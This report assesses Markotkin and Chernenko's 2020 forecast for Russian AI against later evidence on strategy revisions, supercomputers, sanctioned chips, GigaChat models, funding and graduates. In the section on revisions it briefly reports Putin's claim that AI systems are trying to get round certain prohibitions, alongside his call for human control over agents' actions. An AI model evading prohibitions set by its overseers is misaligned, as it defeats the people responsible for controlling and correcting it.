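# Nikolay Markotkin on Russia's AI ambitions and the reality

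## Who Markotkin is and which strategy he assessed

Nikolay Markotkin is a Russian analyst who worked at the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow non-profit that advises Russian ministries and organisations on foreign policy. In August 2020 he and the journalist Elena Chernenko assessed Russia's prospects in artificial intelligence (AI) for the Carnegie Moscow Center, then the Russian branch of an American research institute. Their commentary, the Carnegie Endowment's *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), discusses the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence Through 2030, which President Vladimir Putin had approved ten months earlier. They concluded that Russia could not catch up with the United States and China but could lead in certain areas, a conclusion that can now be checked against six years of results. Putin has revised the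 strategy since then, and on 26 November 2026 he proposed updating it again.

### Markotkin and his two texts on AI

The fullest description of Markotkin's career is a short note in a RIAC collection, *International and Social Consequences of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Karelov, Karlyuk and colleagues, 2018, Working Paper 44). It lists him as programme manager for relations with the media and government bodies, and as a doctoral student at the sociological research centre of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Three of his four co-authors worked in computing and the fourth was a lawyer. Markotkin's background in sociology fits the kind of evidence he and Chernenko used in their 2020 commentary, which included published rankings, official statements, budgets, and counts of companies and universities. They did not try to measure how well any Russian AI system performs.

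RIAC is close to the state whose plans Markotkin was judging. Its president in 2018, Igor Ivanov, had been Russia's foreign minister from 1998 to 2004 and then secretary of the Security Council until 2007. Besides its advisory work, RIAC presents the Russian view of world problems at international meetings. Markotkin handled RIAC's dealings with government, so it is somewhat surprising that he wrote that a presidential strategy would probably miss its main aim. He and Chernenko were giving only their own opinion. Carnegie takes no institutional position on policy, and RIAC attached a similar disclaimer to the working paper.

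Markotkin has two known signed texts on AI. The first is "A Brave New World without Work", a 2018 essay on automation and employment that RIAC reprinted in Working Paper 44. The second is the 2020 commentary, the only text the Carnegie Endowment lists under his name. His co-author, Chernenko, covered foreign policy for the Moscow newspaper Kommersant.

Working Paper 44 warns in its introduction of an AI arms race and places military AI in a "grey zone" of international law. The introduction is unsigned, so it cannot safely be read as Markotkin's early view, even though he was one of the volume's seven production editors.

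### The strategy as he and Chernenko read it

According to Markotkin and Chernenko, Russia was virtually the only large country without an AI strategy until October 2019. This was odd because Putin had said more than once that whoever led in AI would become master of the world.

The strategy called for Russia to significantly improve its position in AI by 2024. By 2030, Russia was to close the gap with developed countries and hold a leading world position in certain AI-related areas. These targets served broader economic aims, including a 50 percent rise in the number of organisations engaged in technological innovation and a productive export sector, chiefly in manufacturing and agriculture.

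The strategy put research first among its means, promising to support both state and private science. It expected Russian researchers to gain significantly more citations, patents and registered technical solutions by 2024. To build skills, it proposed recruiting specialists from abroad, adding AI modules at every level of education and retraining workers. It planned special attention to teaching mathematics and science in combination with the humanities. Russian universities were to make up the shortage of specialists by building world-class programmes. For software, the strategy favoured domestic development and open-source libraries, which are collections of code that anyone may use and alter. It also called for more accessible and higher-quality data and better hardware. Meanwhile, the government was rewriting legal rules that hindered new products such as driverless vehicles, and wanted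 to cooperate with other countries on standards and certification.

The strategy's military objectives are limited to a phrase about "guaranteeing national security", and Markotkin and Chernenko judged that the document as a whole clearly favours commercial uses. They still discussed weapons a good deal in their own commentary, because they thought the military sector was one of the strongest parts of Russian AI.

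Most of the aims for 2024 use the word "significantly" rather than a figure. The strategy, as the commentary describes it, showed which way the government wanted each indicator to move but gave almost no threshold for judging whether an aim had been met. Markotkin and Chernenko do give figures for conference publications and trained specialists, but these run to 2030, and the commentary presents them as the expected result of state plans for grants and new courses.

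Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which is state-owned, was involved in nearly every part of the policy. Its president, German Gref, was one of the driving forces behind the strategy, and the bank coordinated the drafting. It also drew up a road map for AI spending through 2024 under a government contract. Markotkin and Chernenko call the result largely corporate. The other participants were the internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru Group and the oil company Gazprom Neft.

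The same companies that had helped to write the strategy then founded the AI Russia Alliance on 9 November 2019 at AI Journey, Sberbank's annual conference, with Putin in attendance. The mobile operator MTS and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state investment fund, joined later. The alliance was to lobby for simpler procedures for introducing AI and for a business voice in driverless transport and in the law on industrial and personal data. It was also to coordinate companies and scientists in carrying out the strategy. Given the companies' role, Markotkin and Chernenko predicted that commercial interests would drive Russian AI in the near future and that large IT companies would matter more than start-ups.

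### The verdict

The conclusion of the 2020 commentary contains two claims, and they need separate handling because different evidence bears on each.

Markotkin and Chernenko wrote that Russia "essentially has no chance" of catching up with Washington and Beijing, even if AI becomes its highest priority. The summary at the head of the commentary makes the claim absolute by dropping the word "essentially". Their two main reasons were that Russia already lagged behind the leading technological powers and that it had a small market for venture capital (money that investors put into young, risky companies).

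Markotkin and Chernenko argued that Russia, under favourable conditions, is "quite capable of becoming a serious player" in AI and might lead locally in certain areas. Those conditions seem to be sensible investment and good use of the country's highly skilled computer specialists and large domestic IT companies. They pointed to the military sector as a traditional strength and thought success was possible elsewhere too. They also placed Russian companies at the forefront of driverless vehicles.

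This claim has no date or measure. The closest the commentary comes to a date is a remark that good investment could deliver results in the medium and long term. It gives no complete list of the areas in question and no test for telling a serious player from a minor one. "Local" leadership most likely means leadership within a particular field of AI, but it could also be read as leadership in a region of the world. The catching-up claim is much easier to test because it names the two countries to compare Russia with.

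Markotkin and Chernenko's verdict is closer to what the strategy promised than it first appears. Under the strategy, Russia was to close the gap with "developed countries", a group far larger than the United States and China, and to lead globally only in certain areas. Markotkin and Chernenko kept the idea of leadership in certain areas but lowered the ambition from global to local. They thought Russia was unlikely to become one of the international leaders in AI in the short and medium term, as the strategy more generally envisaged. They ruled out only parity with the United States and China, so their claim would still hold if Russia overtook Britain or Germany.

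### Revisions since 2019

Putin first revised the strategy in February 2024, by Decree No. 124, which kept the end date of 2030. For assessing the strategy, the main change was that the decree added figures to aims the 2019 text had stated in words, including the yearly number of AI graduates and the total capacity of Russian supercomputers, with 2022 as the baseline.

The state also began to steer AI policy more directly than in 2019, when a bank coordinated the first draft of the strategy. *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry*, by the law firm KKMP, describes an order from Putin to the government and the Presidential Administration to create a headquarters for the AI industry. An analytical centre under the digital ministry already existed, but Putin thought it lacked the administrative weight to set tasks and see them carried out. The order also set the aim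 of using AI products in all key industries by 2030. On 10 April 2026, Putin told a Kremlin meeting of officials and heads of domestic IT firms that a committee would develop the AI strategy and coordinate work on it, according to gmt8press in *Putin announced the establishment of a committee to develop Russia's artificial intelligence strategy* (2026).

Putin made his latest proposal on 26 November 2026, again at AI Journey, where he appeared with Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev. He asked for an update of the national strategy and for approval of a national action plan. Anton Balakirev of the state news site Vesti quotes him in *Putin Proposes Updating Russia's AI Strategy to 2036* (2026) as describing a strategy "designed to run until 2036". It is not clear when the end date moved from 2030 to 2036. Kommersant's *Putin Proposes Updating the National AI Strategy* (2026) also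 gives 2036 as the end date, but the only earlier versions it lists are the 2019 strategy, which covered the period to 2030, and the 2024 update. Putin may have been describing an extension already made or the version he wanted next. Either way, the end date is now six years later than in the strategy that Markotkin and Chernenko examined.

The emphasis has also moved. Putin argued that to hold leading positions, Russia must not only create advanced systems but also organise the joint work of people and autonomous systems, and rebuild management, production, the economy and social services around that task. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko had made a similar point at an AI Journey session reported by HSE, a Moscow university, saying that Russia should lead in applying AI widely as well as in creating it. This ambition differs somewhat from catching up, since a country can use AI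 everywhere without building the best models.

Putin did not give up on Russian-built models, however. Luan Hai of the Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026), in *Putin: Russia Needs to Update Its National AI Strategy to 2036*, drew on the Kremlin's website for a list of four requests:

- digitise large amounts of reliable data and train domestic models on them;
- give users of every mobile operating system a screen on which to choose their AI model or agent, with Russian products among the options;
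- create conditions that speed the spread of Russian models, so that investment in them pays;
- use AI more widely in science and in national technology projects, to shorten the path from research to new products.

Putin's reasons had as much to do with control as with commerce. *Putin: Russia Must Itself Control the Safety of Domestic AI Models* (2026), from the news agency Prime, reports him saying that Russia must itself control the safety, quality and behaviour of its foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products). He also wanted these models to learn Russian values. Otherwise, he argued, AI would suggest someone else's values to millions of people, according to Kommersant's *Putin Calls for Training AI Models on Domestic Values* (2026). He described this as a matter of sovereignty over "our thinking". The choice screen is a mild measure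 for this purpose, because foreign models may stay on the list. But it fits his warning against excessive bans in the same speech, reported in Prime's *Putin at AI Journey* (2026). He also said there that blocking the technology was plainly impossible.

In the infrastructure part of the speech, Putin said that Russia needed to build data centres, modernise its power grids, and plan for cooling and energy supply. Because this requires large investment, he proposed partnerships between the state and private companies to get data centres built, running and connected to the grid quickly. Kommersant also reported an instruction to develop large and small nuclear power plants for AI.

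The strategy that Markotkin and Chernenko described had no counterpart to Putin's passage on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Putin said that agents already conclude contracts and make payments. He wanted the law to define "the steps that they cannot perform without human control and participation", as Balakirev quotes him in *Putin Says Tasks for AI and Humans Must Be Delimited* (2026). He added that AI systems were becoming cleverer and more cunning, and were even trying to get round certain prohibitions. He suggested liability insurance for agents' mistakes, covering both the developer and the service that uses the system. According to Kommersant's *Putin: Legal Norms Are Needed for AI Agents* (2026), digital platforms, banks, business associations and the AI alliance are to agree on draft rules and then take their proposals to the government. The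 alliance's founders had already wanted a say in the law on driverless transport and data in 2019.

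## Computing power, chips and models

Training a large language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, again and again as the model processes trillions of fragments of text. Developers use graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once, and the largest models need thousands of them working together. Training Yandex's YaLM-100B model took 65 days on 800 A100 chips from the American company Nvidia, according to AlphaNeural's *YaLM 100B*, and would have taken about 142 years on a single A100.

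### Counting supercomputers

Markotkin and Chernenko measured computing power with the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the 500 most powerful supercomputers whose owners submit results. Russia had three machines on the list, or 0.6 percent. China had 228 (45.6 percent), the United States 117 (23.4 percent) and Japan 29. The percentages for China and the United States match BestHub's breakdown of the November 2019 list, so the figures probably come from that edition.

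They also described two new machines as signs of progress. At the end of 2018 the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech), near Moscow, launched Zhores, which ran at about one petaflop, or a million billion arithmetic operations a second. Its owners expected to raise that to two or three petaflops. A year later Sberbank launched Christofari, which ran at about 6.7 petaflops and was then the fastest computer in Russia and the 29th fastest in the world. In February 2020 Putin endorsed a plan for a network of supercomputers, with second-tier computing centres in large cities.

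Russia had five supercomputers on the newest list, which TOP500 (2026) announced on 16 November. The table compares Markotkin and Chernenko's counts with the new ones from *68th Edition of the Ranking of the Most Powerful Supercomputers Published* (2026), by the Russian technology site OpenNET. Russia's share of total performance is the combined speed of its five machines, about 69 petaflops, divided by the total for the list.

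| Country | Machines in the 2020 commentary | Machines, November 2026 | Share of total performance, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 3 (0.6%) | 5 (1.0%) | about 0.35% |
| China | 228 (45.6%) | 18 (3.6%) | 12% |
| United States | 117 (23.4%) | 163 (32.6%) | 37.5% |
| Japan | 29 (5.8%) | 46 (9.2%) | 8% |

Counting machines clearly understates China's lead over Russia. China had 76 machines for every Russian one in the commentary and has fewer than four now, but Chinese owners submit far fewer results than before. They still submit some, and Eastmoney's *TOP500 Adds 28 Supercomputers* reports chips from the Chinese firms Hygon and MetaX on the November list. One of the 18 Chinese machines, LineShine in Shenzhen, is the fastest on the list. At 2,198 petaflops, it is about 32 times as fast as the five Russian machines combined.

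The size of the machines already mattered in 2019, when the United States had about half as many as China but, according to BestHub, 37.1 percent of the total performance to China's 32.3 percent.

A high rank is also a poor guide to how useful a machine is for AI. The TOP500 ranks machines by how fast they solve a large system of equations with high-precision arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses faster, less precise arithmetic. LineShine came only fourth on a separate test that allows lower precision. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* attributes this to the machine's lack of dedicated low-precision chips. The Russian machines are small, but their GPUs suit AI work well.

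The TOP500's largest gap is that owners do not have to submit their machines. The Next Platform (2025) warns that the list "by no means encapsulates" the whole market for high-performance computing. This matters more each year because, as *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) reports, AI data centres are absorbing new hardware. Only 27 machines on the list were new in November, the fewest in its history. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American cloud companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Open Systems' *China Still Leads the Top500 Ranking* (2026). Russia is therefore probably much further behind the United States than the TOP500 suggests.

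### Whose chips Russia uses

Markotkin and Chernenko counted computers but did not discuss who made the chips inside them, and their commentary does not mention sanctions. Christofari's essential parts were American. Sberbank's launch announcement, carried by Finextra, names Nvidia as its partner and describes a system of Nvidia DGX-2 computers with Tesla V100 chips.

The commentary's best example of Russian progress depended on a foreign supplier that could stop selling. That risk was visible in 2020, though it looked small. The United States had sanctioned T-Platforms, a leading Russian supercomputer maker, in 2013, and Western countries restricted exports of technology with military uses after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. But Epifanova (2023), in *Tech Sanctions Against Russia*, considers the sanctions from before 2014 insignificant in scale, and Nvidia was openly working with Sberbank.

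The optimistic part of their account held up well for a short time. Sberbank presented Christofari Neo in November 2021, according to Financial IT's *Sber Presents Its New Supercomputer, Christofari Neo* (2021). The supercomputer had more than 700 A100 chips and a speed of nearly 12 petaflops. DatacenterDynamics' *Sberbank launches the most powerful supercomputer in Russia, Christofari Neo* reports that Yandex's Chervonenkis, at 21.5 petaflops, soon took the national record. OpenNET's figures show that Russia had two machines on the list in 2020 and seven in 2021.

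The number then fell to six and later to five. Yandex owns three of the remaining machines and Sberbank owns two, including the original Christofari. Four use A100 chips and the fifth uses the older V100. All five have slipped since June and now rank between 107th and 273rd. No newer Russian machine seems to have entered the ranking.

By contrast, Russia's neighbours Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan can buy Nvidia's current products, though neither has an AI industry comparable to Russia's. Kazakhstan has two machines with Nvidia's newer H200 chips, which together reach 38 petaflops, more than half the Russian total. Uzbekistan has a smaller machine with the still newer B200.

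### The supply of chips after February 2022

The Russian companies MCST and Baikal Electronics designed their own processors, the Elbrus and Baikal lines, but relied on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture them. According to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* (2026), TSMC suspended shipments immediately after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In June, Taiwan banned exports to Russia of processors above certain limits, including a clock speed of 25 megahertz and an arithmetic unit 32 bits wide, which every modern processor exceeds.

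More than 300,000 finished or partly finished processors remained stuck in Taiwan, and Baikal Electronics froze production of its server chip, the Baikal-S. In December 2022 the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, acknowledged that Russia owned the designs but had no factory able to make the chips. Baikal and Elbrus are general-purpose processors, so even with a factory they could not have replaced Nvidia's GPUs for training large models. Russia would also have no factory to make a GPU of its own. Mikron, the country's oldest chip company, makes chips for bank cards and identity documents and is far behind TSMC.

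American rules closed off most of the alternatives. In 2022 the United States applied its Foreign Direct Product Rule to a whole country for the first time. Under it, a company anywhere in the world needs an American licence to send Russia a controlled product if that product was made with listed American equipment, components or technology. The US authorities refuse nearly all such licences. Since almost all high-end chips depend on American software or tools at some stage, Epifanova concludes that the rule cuts off the whole Russian economy from them, as well as the army.

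The Russian government looked into moving production of Baikal and Elbrus processors to SMIC and Hua Hong, two Chinese chip manufacturers. Changing factories would have meant redesigning the processors almost completely, and the Chinese companies were unwilling because they feared secondary sanctions, which are penalties on foreign firms that help a sanctioned country.

Epifanova cites trade data showing that by late 2022 Russia's monthly chip imports were almost back to their pre-war average, with more than half coming from China. But smaller Chinese companies did most of the new business in Russia, while Huawei closed the Moscow division that sold data storage and telecommunications equipment. Fear of losing Western markets is enough to explain how the companies behaved, though Epifanova may also be right that Beijing has no interest in a technologically competitive Russia.

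Russian AI developers have to rely mainly on grey imports, restricted hardware bought through intermediaries. The Russia Program describes this as workable but unstable, since it costs more and produces less reliable systems. Sberbank clearly has access to some newer chips. The Russian benchmark MERA lists 32 Nvidia H100s as the hardware used to test GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, one of the bank's language models. That is enough to run such a model but far too few to train it. None of the Russian machines in the TOP500 contains an H100. Sberbank may have bought the chips through intermediaries or rented them abroad.

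The model card (a developer's technical description) for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, which Sberbank released in July 2026, provides stronger evidence. The developers trained the model entirely in an eight-bit number format that the A100's hardware does not support, so they probably had a sizeable cluster of newer chips that the TOP500 does not list.

Chips also need buildings and electricity. Excluding unregistered cryptocurrency mining, Russian data centres had about 2.6 gigawatts of grid-connected capacity in April 2024, roughly 1 percent of the country's generating capacity. That November, Sberbank and T-Bank, a large private bank formerly called Tinkoff, said it was getting harder to find sites in Moscow and St Petersburg. According to The Russia Program, finding land for a 60-megawatt facility can take up to three years. The price of rack space in Moscow data centres rose 35 percent in 2024.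 The shortage is partly a domestic problem, so ending sanctions would not solve it at once.

### Which models are Russian

A company with few chips can avoid most of the cost of training by starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further. T-Bank built its T-lite and T-Pro models, released in late 2024, by training the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 further on Russian text, books, code and its own data. T-Pro 2.0 is based on Qwen 3. T-Bank says this approach costs up to 90 percent less than training from scratch.

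The Russia Program goes further, saying that Russian companies can adapt existing models on small clusters but "cannot train them from scratch". It also says that leading models from Yandex and Sberbank are "reportedly" Chinese models with additional training. This does not fit what Sberbank's developers have published.

*GigaChat Family* (GigaChat team, 2025) describes training a model from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), using more than 256 GPUs. The model has 20 billion parameters but uses only about 3.3 billion at each step, because its design, called a mixture of experts, sends each token through a few specialised parts of the network. This saves a great deal of computing, and the developers report twice the training speed of a conventional model of similar size. They also built their own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, to handle Russian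 words efficiently. English still made up nearly 64 percent of their selected web text, and Russian about 26 percent.

Sberbank later scaled up this approach. *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, its flagship from earlier in 2026, has 702 billion parameters, and GigaChat 3.5 Ultra has 432 billion. Sberbank says it trained the first model in this series from scratch on its own data, using a design inspired by DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model. For version 3.5 it changed the design considerably and published the base model and snapshots from its training, which outside researchers can examine. The training data remain closed, so none of this is independent proof. But the evidence for training from scratch is detailed, while The Russia Program offers only a report to the contrary. Sberbank still borrows Chinese ideas and uses American chips.

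It is less clear whether the newest models behind YandexGPT and the assistant Alice began as Chinese ones. Yandex was evidently able to train YaLM-100B, a model with 100 billion parameters, on its A100 cluster, but its current models may have a different origin. The GigaChat team, a competitor, complains that YandexGPT's developers disclose too little about its design and training.

### How the models perform

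Sberbank's own tests put GigaChat 3.5 Ultra close to DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model from late 2025. Across 15 tests, the Russian model averages 60.1 and DeepSeek 61.0. The average hides large differences between tasks:

| Test | What it measures | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERA | Tasks in Russian | 67.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 42.6 | 44.8 |
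| MATH 500 | Mathematics problems | 86.0 | 91.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Multi-step work on a computer's command line | 13.48 | 29.21 |

GigaChat is ahead in Russian but far behind on command-line work, which is closest to what AI agents do. The choice of rival also favors Sberbank. Its developers did compare the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash with their base model, which hasn't had the final training that turns it into an assistant, but not with the finished assistant. Their results have no column for any American model.

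The choice of tests can matter just as much. In the model card for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, Sberbank reported that the model scored a higher average than an older DeepSeek V3 model on tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programming problems. Only the successor's card shows that version 3.1 solved just 8.6 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The successor solved 42.6 percent, an impressive gain for one release, but the earlier average was a poor guide to performance on practical software work.

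Results on MERA also need some caution, because Alena Fenogenova, lead author on the paper that introduced the benchmark, also supervised research for the GigaChat paper. In the GigaChat paper's results, an earlier flagship, GigaChat 2 MAX, scored 0.670 on MERA, just below the American model Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.682 and above GPT-4o at 0.642. Human test-takers scored 0.852. So in 2025 Sberbank could come close to some good American models on Russian-language tasks. This is narrower than general parity, but it is the kind of local strength that Markotkin and Chernenko thought possible.

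### Did sanctions help?

Raveena Shivashankar argues in *The Kremlin* (2026), an article for the Indian foreign-policy institute Gateway House, that sanctions pushed Russia towards self-reliance. Western cloud companies withdrew, and the state filled the gaps with public money and tax exemptions under a decree of March 2022. Sberbank and Yandex launched GigaChat and YandexGPT in 2023. Shivashankar also cites MosMedAI, a platform that now analyses medical images for 2,000 hospitals in 74 regions. She accepts that Russia does not compete at the level of the United States or China.

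Firstpost's *Russia's uncomfortable advantage in the age of sanctions* (2025) makes much the same case, though it deserves less weight because it is a sponsored article. It reports that Sberbank had spent a decade hiring researchers and building data centres before access to Western suppliers narrowed, so the bank already had much of what it needed.

The argument is most convincing about demand, because the loss of foreign suppliers gave Russian companies a protected market and a good reason to build their own services. Russian models also improved under sanctions. On MERA, Sberbank's earlier ruGPT-3.5 scored 0.213, less than a third of GigaChat 2 MAX's result. But the launch dates are weak evidence for the argument, because companies in many countries released chatbots in 2023 after the success of ChatGPT.

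The argument is much weaker on supply. Shivashankar describes a sovereign Russian system running from chips to models and cites ALTAI, a Russian chip modelled on the brain, yet Sberbank's team tested its flagship model on Nvidia hardware. At least one company is within reach of building the Russian models Putin wants, but not of training them on Russian-built chips. Most of the computing power Russia has on the TOP500 today comes from purchases made in 2021, while Nvidia was still selling to it.

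## Money, companies and skilled people

Besides running supercomputers, Sberbank was to pay for almost half of Russia's AI plan. The plan's road map called for 244 billion roubles through 2024, including 112 billion from the bank and 91 billion from the federal budget. In their Carnegie Endowment commentary, Markotkin and Chernenko called investment on this scale unique for Russian science but far smaller than what the leading countries spend.

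### The road map beside other countries' plans

The road map was worth $3.3 billion, or about $0.7 billion a year over five years, at the exchange rate Markotkin and Chernenko used elsewhere in the commentary (about 73 roubles to the dollar). The table compares it with their figures for other countries.

| Spender | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, whole road map | $3.3 billion | 2020–2024 |
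| Russia, federal budget only | $1.2 billion | 2020–2024 |
| Germany | $3.3 billion | through 2025 |
| Britain | $1.3 billion | plan announced in 2018 |
| US government, AI research | $4.9 billion | 2020 alone |
| US venture investors, AI start-ups | over $8 billion | 2018 alone |
| Tianjin, a single Chinese city | $16 billion | fund under consideration |

The US government's research funding for one year was almost 50 percent more than the Russian plan provided for five years. China as a whole was investing tens of billions of dollars a year.

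Markotkin and Chernenko thought the road map "quite comparable" with the plans of other technologically advanced countries. This is a little generous, because they expected private investors to roughly double the British and German figures, whereas the Russian total already included Sberbank's money. The federal share of that total was close to the British figure but well under half the German one.

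Sberbank's promise of 112 billion roubles also did less for Russian AI than it appears to. According to Petrella, Miller and Cooper (2020) in *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, almost 55 billion was for AI in Sberbank's own business, 34 billion for developing software and only 13 billion for scientific research. They suspect that the bank would have made many of these investments anyway.

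### What the state paid

The plan's projected cost had already fallen before Markotkin and Chernenko wrote about it. Sberbank first estimated it at 392 billion roubles, and the government approved that version in October 2019. Four months later the total was 244 billion. Money from outside the budget fell from about 335 billion to 152 billion, while federal funding rose from 57 billion to 91 billion.

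Sberbank had also designed a federal AI project that ran alongside the road map, and Markotkin and Chernenko complained of "some confusion" between the two. The project was to receive 90.5 billion roubles of federal money through 2024, but then the pandemic hit the budget. When the government approved the project in August 2020, the same month as the commentary, the federal contribution was down to 29.4 billion. The budget for 2021–2023 contained a little over 16.5 billion roubles in AI subsidies, according to *Draft resolutions have been prepared concerning the allocation of 16.5 billion rubles* (2021), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

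The *National strategy* page of Russia's national AI portal lists the project's final financing as 24.1 billion roubles from the budget and 5.1 billion from other sources. The budget figure is about 27 percent of the original plan. The government set aside 5.2 billion roubles ($54 million) for 2024, according to TASS's *Russian authorities budget around $54.05 mln for AI development in 2024* (2023). American agencies spent nearly 60 times as much, $3.1 billion, on AI research in the 2023 fiscal year, according to NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research.

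These Russian figures are allocations, and it is harder to establish how much the state spent. KORUS Consulting's *"Digital Economy" Made Up the Missing 35% of Spending in December 2024* (2025) covers only the parent programme, which spent 99.7 percent of its 2024 budget, about a third of it in December. If the AI project used a similar share of its budget, the state spent most of the 24.1 billion. Sberbank's own spending is additional and probably mattered more.

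The state divided its money among many recipients. Almost 300 AI start-ups shared 1.6 billion roubles in grants in the first eleven months of 2022, according to AK&M's *For 11 months, 300 AI startups received state support* (2022). That is an average of a little over 5 million roubles each, or less than $100,000. According to Realnoe Vremya's *Vyacheslav Fedulov*, six research centres were to get 7 billion roubles by the end of 2024, a third of it from outside the budget, and nearly a billion went to 116 regional hackathons (short programming contests).

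The state has continued to fund research centres since the project ended. Skoltech (2025), one of the winners of the latest competition, puts each centre's grant at 301 million roubles for 2025 and 375 million for 2026, with industrial partners adding at least 30 percent. These sums can sustain a good laboratory, but they are small compared with the cost of training a large model.

### Start-ups

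Markotkin and Chernenko took their start-up counts from the company database Tracxn, which listed 168 AI start-ups in Russia, 6,903 in the United States and 1,013 in China. They thought the numbers were somewhat exaggerated because some of the companies listed were twenty or thirty years old, but they still used them as a rough guide to how much venture capital each country put into AI.

That seems fair. Petrella and colleagues used the same database in April 2020 and found more start-ups in all three countries, with 193 in Russia, 8,161 in the United States and 1,226 in China. But the proportions hardly differ. In both sets, there are a little over 40 American start-ups and about six Chinese ones for every Russian one.

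A count of start-ups misses much of Russian AI, because established companies dominate it. The road map listed 400 companies working on AI, more than twice Tracxn's figure. But the large Russian companies are small by international standards. Gokhberg, Turovets and colleagues estimate in *Artificial Intelligence in Russia: Technologies and Markets* (HSE, 2025) that five American technology companies spent about $227 billion on research and development in 2023, and five Chinese ones about $47 billion. Not all of this went on AI, but the American figure for one year is nearly 70 times the total for the whole Russian road map.

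### Universities and the use of AI in business

Markotkin and Chernenko did find signs of strength in Russia's universities, sixteen of which appeared in a 2019 world ranking of 684 institutions for computer science, although only Moscow State University and ITMO in St Petersburg made the top hundred. Such a ranking is evidence about the quality of the best departments, but not about how many people they train. Petrella and colleagues were much gloomier about the number of people trained, citing a 2019 OECD report in which less than 1 percent of Russian graduates had taken a degree in information and communications technology.

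The other sign of strength was Microsoft's finding that 30 percent of Russian companies were actively implementing AI, the highest share among the countries it studied, where the average was 22.3 percent. Markotkin and Chernenko saw this as a competitive advantage. But companies can use AI without building it, so the result shows demand for the technology rather than an ability to produce it.

A newer survey points the same way, though it covers only Russia's 300 largest companies. The consultancy Yakov and Partners found that 54 percent of them used AI in at least one business function in 2024, according to www1.ru's *More than Half of Major Russian Companies Implemented AI in Business Processes* (2025). None confirmed using it on a full scale. This does not establish a rise from Microsoft's 30 percent, since big companies generally adopt AI first. Gokhberg and colleagues say that demand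 in Russia comes mainly from large business, because AI is expensive, specialists are scarce and some industries have yet to digitise basic operations. The survey did not compare Russia with other countries, so it cannot show whether Russia is still ahead.

In 2024, large Russian companies used more Russian generative AI than OpenAI products for the first time. This shift is consistent with the protected market that sanctions created.

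How companies use AI varies a good deal by industry. Among organisations that already had AI in 2024, 87.5 percent of those in trade used it to process images, while 84.2 percent of those in finance used it to process text, according to HSE.

### Papers and graduates

Markotkin and Chernenko gave two numerical targets for 2030, and both now have interim results.

| Measure, per year | 2018 | Latest | Target for 2030 |
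|---|---|---|---|
| Russian papers at top AI conferences | 30 | 111 (2024) | 500 |
| AI specialists trained | 650 | 3,800 (2023) | 6,000 |

The Russian science ministry's *Publications on Artificial Intelligence Exceeded Targets in 2024* reports 111 papers, against a plan of 90 for the year. Russia is slightly behind the pace needed to reach 500. Going from 30 to 500 in twelve years takes steady growth of about 26 percent a year, which would have produced 122 papers by 2024. Russia would need about 28 percent a year from here, which is possible but difficult, especially now that the federal project behind these results has ended. More papers also may not mean a larger share of the world's research, because the conferences themselves have grown.

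The target of 6,000 specialists looks much easier to meet. In another HSE report, *Artificial Intelligence in Russia: Development and Application*, Rudnik, Abashkin and colleagues (2025) surveyed every Russian university that teaches AI. They counted 3,800 graduates of specialised AI programmes in 2023 and 42,300 students still enrolled. Assuming 72 percent of entrants finish, they expect 6,000 master's graduates a year by 2025 and 8,700 bachelor's graduates by 2027. Either group alone would meet the target years early.

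However, some of the growth may come from older courses with revised content, because a programme counts as specialised if its university either designed it or updated it to fit an official list of AI skills. Universities also lack equipment. Depending on the group, they have between 15 and 85 percent of the GPU capacity they need for teaching. Those new to AI are so short of computing resources that they can hardly develop specialised programmes.

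Rudnik and colleagues also surveyed about 2,000 organisations that use AI, and 49.9 percent still reported trouble hiring AI specialists. The figure was 70.3 percent in information and communications. Over a third of all the organisations said they lacked the money to attract qualified people.

The targets also don't measure how many of the people trained stay in Russia. Emigration was a problem well before the invasion of Ukraine. Petrella and colleagues put it at more than 100,000 Russians a year across all occupations, and note that Russian developers earned about a quarter of what American developers did. Half of Russian doctoral students had expressed interest in leaving.

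The war made this worse. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026), the economist Aleksei Kiselev writes that "huge numbers of specialists" emigrated, but he gives no figure, so it is unclear how far the new graduates make up for the loss. They could not do so quickly in any case, because they lack the experience of engineers who have already trained large models.

### Why Russia lags

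Markotkin and Chernenko gave Russia's existing lag as one of two main reasons for their pessimism, but that restates the problem. If they meant that Russia started late, this is true of the government's strategy but less true of the companies. Sberbank created a venture fund for AI and other technologies in 2016, and Yandex launched its voice assistant Alice in 2017, two years before the strategy.

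The shortage of venture capital is a better explanation, but it leaves open why investors stayed away. Some Russians see money as part of the answer. Ilya Nachvin, interviewed about Tatarstan's regional AI programme in Realnoe Vremya's *Ilya Nachvin*, said that Russia was not overtaking the United States and China because it lacked trillions of dollars to invest. Tatarstan has budgeted 5 billion roubles for 2026–2030.

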